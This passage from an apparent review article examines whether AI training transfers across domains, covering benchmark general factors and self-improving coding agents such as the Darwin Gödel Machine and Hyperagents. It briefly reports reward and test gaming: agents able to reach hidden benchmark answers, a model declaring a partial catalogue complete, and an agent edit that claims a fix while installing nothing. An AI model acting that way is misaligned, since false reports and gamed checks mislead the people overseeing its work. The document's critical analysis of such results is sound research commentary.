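| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

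The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about 42 of 731 tasks. Office work cannot have taught the model how those software projects were organised, so the researchers looked for changes in how it worked. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%. It also reread the same information less often, and its changes added 112 lines of code on average, down from 416.

The same differences appeared in office tasks. When asked to catalogue a library, the original model wrote a partial file of 44 books, read the file back and reported that the catalogue was complete. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both had the same 347 authors. In a coding task, the original model checked only that its new functions were available, while the trained model searched for older code that still relied on the previous version.

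Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, call the underlying ability goal-directed execution. It consists of choosing the right immediate goal, keeping track of the situation, holding on to the original requirements and verifying the result. They argue that training changed how the model organised and applied what it knew, but they present the causal link to long tasks as a hypothesis.

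That caution is justified, partly because an attempt that met none of the task's criteria could still earn a minimum reward of 0.4 out of 1 for effort, by making six tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally. Some of the improvement may come from trying harder. Checking and stable goals earned no such reward, but the model could have copied both from Kimi K2.6. The study has only one training run, no confidence intervals and no control that trained equally long on something else. Training a copy of the model on Kimi K2.6's attempts at short tasks would help show whether long tasks caused the improvement. The Toolathlon result is even weaker evidence, because the office tasks reused some of that benchmark's tools.

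*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, from the same company, supports the idea that a habit of checking can carry over to new kinds of task. In one test, the trained model had to write a program to decompress files but had no compressed files to try it on. It first wrote a compressor so that it could check whether its decompressor recovered the originals. Its training had included no compression tasks, but had repeatedly required it to check its own work without a reference solution. Training on coding raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro by 4.7 points, less than the other model gained from training on office work. This doesn't show that office work is better preparation for coding, because the model trained on coding already solved 60.1% of the benchmark before training and had less room to improve.

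### Scores that rise together

People also infer generality by comparing finished models, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed a single general intelligence, or *g*, to explain it. Researchers usually measure this pattern with the correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

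Suppose that many models have taken three benchmarks, with these invented correlations:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Law | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models. When all the correlations are equal and positive, this sum's share of the variation is the total of any row of the correlation matrix divided by the number of benchmarks, here 2.6 ÷ 3 = 87%. With no correlation, it would be 1 ÷ 3 = 33%. A single factor that accounts for most of the variation is called a common or general factor.

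In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac called it "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has absorbed from its training. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores among 156 models. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the figure for people is usually 40% to 60%.

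Krakauer also found that the factor may be weakening. It accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among those from late 2024 and 2025, when companies began to release models specialised in reasoning. The second figure is based on only four models, so the evidence for a decline is very weak.

The research organisation Epoch AI turns the common factor into a running score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It places models and benchmarks on one scale and fits a curve for each benchmark:

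expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, which the method infers from the scores of models that took several benchmarks.
- s is the slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 145 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73% and one at 155 should score 88%. Only differences on the scale are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

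The index works because models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on different benchmarks. The correlation was almost as high for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

### Why a common factor is not transfer

Transfer happens within one model, whereas a common factor is a pattern across many models that can appear without any transfer. Suppose every AI company employs separate teams for mathematics, coding and law, and each team's training data improves performance only in its own subject. If richer companies spend more on all three teams, their models will score higher in all three subjects, and the correlations between subjects will be close to 1, even though more math training would not improve any model's knowledge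 of law.

Model size and release date can also make scores on different tests correlate. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at nearly everything and later ones good at nearly everything, that models learn from overlapping web data, and that developers aim at the same benchmarks. Psychologists have a similar dispute about *g*, the common factor in human test scores. Those scores correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, but the cognitive training programmes reviewed by Sala and colleagues had almost no effect on unrelated abilities. So even in people, a strong common factor does not mean that practising one skill improves the rest.

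Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world, where one ability governs performance on everything, and a "contingent" world, where developers have to work for each improvement separately. In its analysis of models up to about GPT-5, one large component accounted for roughly half the variation in benchmark scores, and a second accounted for much less. Models high on the second component were good at acting as agents and comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Most were Anthropic's Claude models, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

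Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional in areas where it had invested less. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The single-domain experiments are a more direct test. In a purely deep world, training that raised a model's math score should also have raised its scores in other subjects, but in several of these studies some of those other scores fell. However, most of the models were small, and a few thousand math problems are a tiny addition to pretraining. Pretraining could still produce broad abilities that later training on one subject hardly changes.

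The best defense of the common factor is that it predicts results on tests that weren't used to calculate it. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to a summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the index, the combined score predicts these horizons better than a typical single benchmark does. That is enough for forecasting, so users can reasonably expect a new model with a high index to do well on many tasks that nobody has yet tested.

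But the prediction also holds in the contingent world, provided that the new test covers something developers have been working to improve. METR's tasks are largely software and research work, which every leading company trains for. Epoch AI suggests checking whether the factor also predicts scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual. However, nobody outside the companies knows what a model was trained on, so outsiders can't tell what is unusual for it.

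## How self-improving coding agents work and are tested

Training on mathematics or office work changes a model's weights, but a self-improving coding agent keeps the weights frozen and rewrites its scaffold, the code and prompts around the model. Any gains must come from changes that people can read, which should make it easier to find out what carries over to a new task. But developers have run most of these agents only on small tests and report the best of many versions, so the size of the gains is often uncertain.

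Several of these systems take their name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, which described a program that could rewrite any part of itself after proving that the change would help. Nobody can prove this about a real coding agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the changed agent solves more programming tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

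The process starts from one simple agent. It has a frozen model, a tool for running commands and a tool that can view or overwrite a whole file. The system then produces 80 new agents, each in the same way:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a bug report.
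3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which creates a new agent. The old version stays in the archive.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the top two attempts another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

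An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

An agent that scores 50% and has four working children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent. This weighting keeps the search from concentrating on the current leader. The best agent found on SWE-bench Verified had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A version of the system that kept only the latest working agent reached 23.0%, and one that always edited the top scorer reached 39.7%.

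The full system raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits in both runs and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the Polyglot exercises. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The improvements during these runs were in how the agent used the models, which were not themselves trained further. For example, the agent gained an editing tool that could show selected lines and replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

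### Why coding is a special case

Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so the skills a coding agent uses in its work overlap with those it needs to improve itself. Getting better at legal questions, by contrast, does not make an agent better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at editing itself, in which case each improvement could make the next one easier.

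In a control run to test this assumption, the original agent made all the edits, however good its successors became. The control scored 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 11 percentage points below the full system. The result supports the assumption, but the control cost less than half as much to run, and a single pair of runs could differ by several points by chance.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the assumption holds only loosely. They compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was about 0.29 in a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 in a run of another system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Some high-scoring agents produced poor successors, and some mediocre agents produced excellent ones. The correlations may be so low partly because each score comes from few tasks and so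 depends partly on luck.

Even within coding, it is uncertain whether improvements speed up later ones. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but that existing studies do not establish reliable acceleration. *Hyperagents* examines whether skill at producing improvements also carries over to other domains.

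### Four other systems

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system in which the best agent so far always makes the next edit. The benchmark score counts for half of an agent's rating, and cost and speed count for a quarter each. The starting agent was much more elaborate than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, with helper agents for subtasks and a supervising model that checked whether it was stuck. In one run of 15 rounds, the system's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

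The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by combining its test results with those of its descendants and taking the share of tasks solved. Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks, but its children solved only 15 of 60. Its score is 27 ÷ 80 = 34%. Agent B solved only 8 of 20, but its children solved 36 of 60, so its score is 44 ÷ 80 = 55%. The system will usually edit B next, although A itself solved more tasks. It also assigns test tasks one at a time, so it can stop testing an unpromising agent early.

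In *Group-Evolving Agents*, two parent agents share records of their past edits, failed attempts and test results before each produces a child. This lets a useful tool found in one family spread to another. The system picks parents that score well and solve different tasks from the agents most similar to them. Its best agent on SWE-bench Verified combined eight of nine important tools that the search had discovered, while the best agent from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine combined five.

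The Mendel Gödel Machine uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but gives the agent more evidence before each edit. Besides looking at a single failure, an agent may compare its attempts at two tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness. It may also compare its attempt at a task with another agent's, which can show what a more successful agent did differently.

| System | Model that attempted the tasks | Benchmark | Before | After | Reported cost |
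|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% | $22,000 |
| | o3-mini | Polyglot, 225 tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% | about $5 per 60 tasks |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 17% | 53% | $7,000 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 56.7% | $5,000 for all experiments, including rival methods |
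| | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 20.3% | 30.5% | included above |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified, up to 500 tasks | 20.0% | 71.0% | $13,000 |
| | the same | Polyglot, up to 60 tasks | 38.2% | 88.3% | $1,500 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% | 96 hours on eight GPUs |
| | the same | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% | 40 hours on eight GPUs |

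The rows are weak evidence of which method is best, because the models differ so much. The Mendel Gödel Machine's starting agent, which used a newer model, scored 18 points higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent.

### Transfer within software

Most of these studies also tested whether an agent's improvements helped under new conditions. The clearest results compare the starting agent and the improved agent on the same target:

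| What changed | System | Developed on | Tested on | Starting agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Huxley | SWE-bench Verified | 207 other SWE-bench tasks | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| Benchmark | Darwin | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| | Darwin | Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| | Mendel | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| | Mendel | Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 55.0% |
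| Model | Darwin | SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | same benchmark, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| | Darwin | SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | same benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| | Darwin | Polyglot, o3-mini | same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| | Darwin | Polyglot, o3-mini | same benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| | Mendel | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6 | same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
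| | Mendel | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6 | same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

The Huxley result comes from a larger run, in which the system developed an agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, another selection from the same source, after removing the 93 tasks that the two sets share. The agent gained 5.3 points on these unseen tasks, compared with 8.2 on the tasks used to develop it. Much of the improvement therefore seems to be more than adaptation to particular tasks, though the two sets may not be equally difficult.

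To test transfer between programming languages, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot's Python exercises only. The resulting agent also improved substantially in the other languages, and did about as well in them as an agent developed on all six of the benchmark's languages. Tools for viewing and editing text work the same way in any language, but some other tools don't. Robeyns and colleagues describe an agent that built itself a syntax-based tool for finding where a program defines a name, and they suspect that the tool took advantage of most of their tasks being in Python.

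Agents transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the reverse. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent developed there (30.7%). The Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent developed there. This is likely because an agent that can handle the harder SWE-bench tasks already has most of the skills it needs for Polyglot. SWE-bench tasks may require finding and changing code in several files, while Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch.

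The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent did better in that harder direction. A competing agent, which the Huxley-Gödel Machine developed on the same exercises, fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro and gained only 1.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. These percentages are consistent with subsets of 60 tasks. If so, the competing agent went from solving ten SWE-bench Pro tasks to solving eight, while the Mendel agent went from ten to sixteen.

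Changing the model gave both the largest gain in the table and the smallest, but cross-model transfer does not bear directly on generality.

All of this is near transfer, so it is only weak evidence of abilities outside programming. Within programming, success on unseen tasks makes it unlikely that the agent merely adapted to particular bugs, and success in new languages makes it less likely that it relies on tricks that work only in Python. Robeyns and colleagues also tried their system on competition mathematics and graduate-level science and found little improvement, but this did not test transfer because the agent developed on those questions directly. It also had little room to improve, because its underlying model, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks by itself.

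### Sharing memories instead of code

*Memory Transfer Learning* shows in more detail what coding tasks have in common, using agents that do not edit themselves. GPT-5 mini first attempted tasks from six coding benchmarks, and the researchers turned records of those attempts into memories. When the agent later faced a task from one benchmark, it received the three most relevant memories from the other five.

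The memories came in four formats, from most concrete to most general: a transcript of commands and their results, a workflow with only the useful commands, a written summary, and an "insight" that left out file names and other details. The average score rose from 52.3% without memories to 53.4% with transcripts, 53.8% with workflows, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with insights. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

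| Benchmark | No memory | Transcripts | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 91.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Polyglot | 47.0% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 31.5% | 27.0% | 36.0% |
| ReplicationBench (scientific code) | 11.1% | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MLGym-Bench (machine learning research) | 66.7% | 58.3% | 75.0% |

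The overall gain of 3.7 points is modest. The percentages work out to 257 of 491 tasks solved without memories and 275 with insights. The largest gain, on MLGym-Bench, is one extra task out of twelve.

The researchers had GPT-5 classify the cases in which an insight from memory turned a failure into a success. Only 5.5% of the benefit came from reusing an algorithm. Most came from advice about how to work, such as inspecting the code before editing it, keeping changes small and writing a quick test when no official one is available. In one case, a memory from a programming contest led the agent to test its fix to a large web project, which it had failed to repair without that memory. Agents trained on office work acquired similar habits of checking.

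The harm had similar causes. One agent copied a command from a transcript and got an error because the installed version of a library no longer accepted one of the command's options. Another agent, working on a C++ task, applied a routine for writing files in R. Advice to test one's work could also cause harm when an agent passed its own superficial check and stopped looking at what the task required. More abstract memories were less likely to cause harm, presumably because they left the agent to work out the details.

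A model also benefited from another model's memories, but less than from its own. In single attempts at three benchmarks, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 48.6% without memories, 50.1% with memories from GPT-5 mini and 51.1% with its own.

### How luck can pick the winner

Keeping the best-scoring of many agents inflates the winner's score, sometimes by a lot. Suppose 80 agents all have a true success rate of 30%, and each attempts 60 tasks. On average they solve 18, with a standard deviation from luck alone of √(60 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 3.5 tasks, or about 6 percentage points. Any one agent has only a 1% chance of solving 27 tasks or more, but the chance that at least one of the 80 does so is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. The best score will typically be around 45%, so a researcher who started from a 30% agent would see a gain of 15 points even though none of the agents is better than the first.

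A held-out test removes the illusion. If the winner attempts 60 new tasks, its expected score is 30%, because its earlier luck does not carry over. The starting agent should attempt the same new tasks, in case they are easier or harder. The researcher also has to accept the winner's result, because testing ten finalists on the new tasks and reporting the best score would bring back the illusion on a smaller scale.

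The example assumes that every agent has a 30% chance on every task, but real tasks vary in difficulty, and luck matters only on those that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. If 12 of the 60 tasks are so easy that every agent solves them, 36 are impossible and 12 are toss-ups, the average is still 18 tasks solved, but the best of 80 agents will score about 37% instead of 45%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's main result is much too large to be explained by luck alone. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 20%, the best score among them on 60 tasks would be about 33%. Zhang and colleagues report 50.0%, and they tested their leading agents on 200 tasks, where luck would raise the best score less. Their Polyglot run, however, shows how selection can inflate a score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, while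 the starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. Even 16.5 may be slightly too high, because the full benchmark includes those 50 exercises.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces the problem by choosing its final agent using a pessimistic estimate of each agent's success rate, which penalises agents with few tests. For example, if the estimate is the first percentile of the plausible range, an agent that solved 9 of 10 tasks gets about 53%, and one that solved 40 of 50 gets about 64%. The penalty was necessary because easy tasks finish sooner than hard ones, which makes early scores in a parallel search too high. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks and then do much worse.

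The 207 unseen tasks in that study are the best held-out test on the same kind of work for any of the five systems. The tests on other benchmarks by Zhang and colleagues and in *Mendel Gödel Machine* also count as held out. *Group-Evolving Agents* kept 50 Polyglot exercises out of the feedback that guided its edits, but if the researchers also used those exercises to pick the best agent, its score on them is still partly luck. Robeyns and colleagues report no held-out test. One would help, because their scores on 50 tasks vary widely from round to round. After round 9, the scores were 47%, 46%, 44%, 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. They clearly trend upward over the whole run, but the size of the gain depends a lot on where one stops.

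### Small differences and uneven comparisons

Claims that one method beats another often depend on very few tasks. Given the same number of test attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 tasks (56.7%), the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 (53.3%) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent 30 (50.0%), though the last system broke down before using half of its attempts. On the 207 unseen tasks, the Huxley agent beat SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, by one task (40.1% to 39.6%). The two can fairly be called about equal, but a one-task lead does not show that the machine's design is better.

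Repeated runs would show how much of a difference in scores is due to chance, but they are expensive. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot and got fairly stable scores, with an average of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. *Mendel Gödel Machine* reports that cost limited its number of runs, and one of its results may reflect chance. Removing the comparison between agents lowered the system's Polyglot score from 93.2% to 74.6%. That is below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though the reduced version could do everything the Huxley system does and could also compare tasks. Either comparing tasks is harmful or single runs can differ by at least a few points.

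Differences in computing power also make comparisons uneven. The better agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine cost more to run than the original, partly because some make several attempts at each task. A fairer comparison would give the original agent the same budget. This objection applies less to the Self-Improving Coding Agent, because its selection rule penalises cost and delay. Its average cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70 over the run.

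*Group-Evolving Agents* switched to a stronger model for the last third of its SWE-bench run, so some of the rise from 20.0% to 71.0% may come from the new model. The comparison method had the same switch, but the two methods' final scores probably come from different sets of tasks. A score of 71.0% fits 355 out of 500 tasks and no whole number out of 60, while the comparison method's 56.7% fits 34 out of 60 and no whole number out of 500. The Polyglot scores have the same problem, since 38.2% fits 86 of 225 exercises and 88.3% fits 53 of 60.

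### Problems with SWE-bench and with scores

SWE-bench Verified is a poor sample of software work. All its tasks are in Python, and the 60-task subset that most of these studies use takes 35 tasks from Django, a framework for building websites, and 25 from Sphinx, which generates documentation. The 200-task version adds only one more project, Astropy. An agent can therefore improve its score by becoming good at Django and Sphinx.

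There is some evidence that this happened. *Group-Evolving Agents* lists the edits behind its best agent, and one with a gain of 10 points is called "docutils_debug". Docutils is the library Sphinx is built on. The paper accurately describes its improvements as changes to workflow and tools, but a tool for debugging one library would be useless on most other software.

Because of concerns about contamination, Wang and colleagues also tested their agent on the more recent SWE-bench-Live, where it scored 27.0%, a record for that leaderboard at the time. But they give no score for the starting agent with the same model, so the result doesn't show how much self-improvement contributed.

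Automatic grading can accept an incomplete fix if the project's tests miss a case, and reject a good one if the tests check for a detail that wasn't in the bug report. A search that rewards passing tests will favour any edit that helps agents pass, even if it doesn't help them solve the problem.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposed improvements to the agents could see the benchmark's private tests, though the agents could not see them while attempting tasks. A proposal could in principle have included answers to the tasks. Zhang and colleagues instructed the model to suggest only general changes, and they found no hard-coded solutions when they inspected the agents by hand. The agents also improved on other benchmarks, so hard-coding is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

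Reading the code is worthwhile even when nothing suspicious has happened. Wang and colleagues show an edit in which an agent gave itself a function meant to resolve errors automatically. When a module is missing, the function logs that it "would attempt to install" the module, but it installs nothing and reports that it attempted a fix.

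## Whether skill at self-improvement carries over to new domains

A coding agent that rewrites itself practices both solving programming tasks and improving an agent, and either could carry over to another domain. If the agent then grades mathematics better on its first attempt, a skill has transferred. If it grades no better at first but learns to grade well in fewer attempts, the ability to acquire skills has transferred. That ability is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence, and it is also what people expect from an AI system that speeds up its own development.

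In most self-improving agents, skill at self-improvement is hard to separate from skill at programming, because rewriting an agent is itself programming. *Hyperagents*, which Meta published in March 2026, aims to separate them. The paper's November revision includes an unusually direct test of whether skill at self-improvement transfers to new domains.

### How the system works

A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. The task agent performs tasks such as judging a research paper, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, a fixed procedure written by the researchers determines what to change next.

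The starting hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent sends the task to a frozen model in one call and returns the response. Its meta agent can run commands and edit files, and its whole prompt is an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The code around the meta agent receives the location of earlier test results and the number of attempts left, but the starting prompt includes neither.

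A fixed outer loop, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, picks parents from an archive and tests their modified copies. A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory and number of model calls, but not the model, the tasks, the scoring or the rule for picking parents. In a side experiment, the researchers let hyperagents rewrite that rule, starting from random choice. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

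Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the rewriting in every domain except coding, where an older Claude model did it to match the Darwin Gödel Machine. A 100-iteration run on paper review and robotics used about 84 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 33 million of them for rewriting.

### Gains in three domains

In coding, the system improved about as much as its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (95% interval 0.231 to 0.280), a gain of 18 points compared with the predecessor's 16.5. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reused the released code and found that agents could reach the hidden answers to the coding tasks. The original team confirmed this flaw, though the older models behind the published coding scores may not have exploited it. The paper also found that several open models produced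 no useful improvements when they did the rewriting.

The other two domains shared one run. In paper review, the agent reads a paper submitted to a machine learning conference and predicts whether the conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible.

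| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent kept fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive of earlier agents | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
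| Existing hand-built solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Each score is the median of five runs. The intervals come from resampling those runs, but with only five, their endpoints are just the lowest and highest scores.

The full system clearly beat the version with a fixed meta agent, which suggests that its meta agents got better at producing improvements. However, once the researchers rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for these domains, it performed nearly as well as the full system, and the difference was not significant. So what the hyperagents learned about improvement helped about as much here as one well-written set of instructions.

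*Hyperagents* acknowledges that the starting agent failed at paper review because its answers had the wrong format, and calls this an interface failure. One evolved agent accepted 99% of the papers and was correct on 49%, so an agent that always answered "accept" in the correct format would score around 0.5. Most of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 could come from formatting alone.

A missing format instruction may also have lowered the robotics scores and hidden progress there, because an agent that got none of its first ten papers right received zeros for the remaining tasks in both domains.

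### Measuring the ability to improve

To compare meta agents, the researchers keep one fixed and let it produce new task agents for k iterations. They choose the new agent with the best score on a validation set, which is separate from the test set, and calculate:

imp@k = chosen agent's test score − starting task agent's test score

Suppose a meta agent starts from a task agent with a test score of 0.10 and makes three new agents. Their validation scores are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.50, and their test scores are 0.42, 0.50 and 0.53. The second agent has the best validation score, so imp@3 is its test score minus the original agent's, or 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The third agent did better on the test, but choosing it for that reason would let luck inflate the result.

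The measure counts iterations but not computing power, so an elaborate meta agent may use far more model calls than a simple one in the same 50 attempts. It also depends on the starting score. A meta agent that raises a score from 0.45 to 0.50 gets 0.05, while one that raises it from 0.0 to 0.50 by correcting the answer format gets 0.50. *Hyperagents* mentions that the measure also undervalues gains near the top of the scale, where improvement is harder, but considers it fair for comparing meta agents that start from the same point.

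### From papers and robots to mathematics

The researchers tested transfer on a domain that the hyperagents had never worked on. In each task, the agent receives a problem at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a proposed solution, a reference solution and grading guidelines. It has to label the proposed solution "incorrect", "partial", "almost" or "correct", and its score is the share of labels that match those of human experts. OpenAI's o4-mini did the grading.

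The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots. They wanted agents that had produced good descendants, even if the agents' own scores were modest, so they ranked them by:

growth = average over descendants of (descendant's score − agent's score) × 0.6^(generations between them)

For example, if an agent scores 0.50, its two children score 0.60 and 0.55, and its grandchild scores 0.70, then the agent's growth is (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.36) ÷ 3 = 0.054. The discount favours agents whose descendants improved quickly, because the original agent contributes less to gains made many generations later. The choice did not use any mathematics scores.

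All five transferred hyperagents initially scored 0.0 at grading, so the test showed no direct transfer of skill. The researchers then ran 50 iterations with the meta agent fixed. They also moved each part of the hyperagent separately, resetting the other part to its starting version:

| What the researchers transferred | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
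| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

If transferring the meta agent made no difference, the chance that all five of those runs would beat all five runs without transfer is 1 in 252, so luck is not a plausible explanation. By comparison, agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of 0.0 when the researchers moved them to mathematics.

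The meta agent evidently accounts for nearly all of the gain. But in one run that transferred only the task agent, the starting meta agent made every edit and still produced a gain of 0.56. Most of the improvement is therefore possible without a transferred meta agent, although transferring one makes it far more reliable.

### What a correctly formatted answer is worth

The starting grader scored 0.0 because its answers, as in paper review, were in the wrong format, so the score doesn't measure o4-mini's ability to grade. An agent that always returned "correct" would do much better. One evolved grader's prompt includes an estimate that about 35% of the solutions deserve full marks, and if that is right, such an agent would score about 0.35.

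A fairer starting point would be one call to o4-mini with a plain prompt and a valid format. *Hyperagents* does not report its score, but two other results give some idea of it.

*Hyperagents* uses a hand-built grader, ProofAutoGrader, for comparison. Its prompt includes a detailed scoring rubric and a procedure to follow, but it makes only one call to o4-mini. It scored 0.670 on the same test tasks, higher than the transferred hyperagents' median of 0.630. So o4-mini could already grade at that level with suitable instructions.

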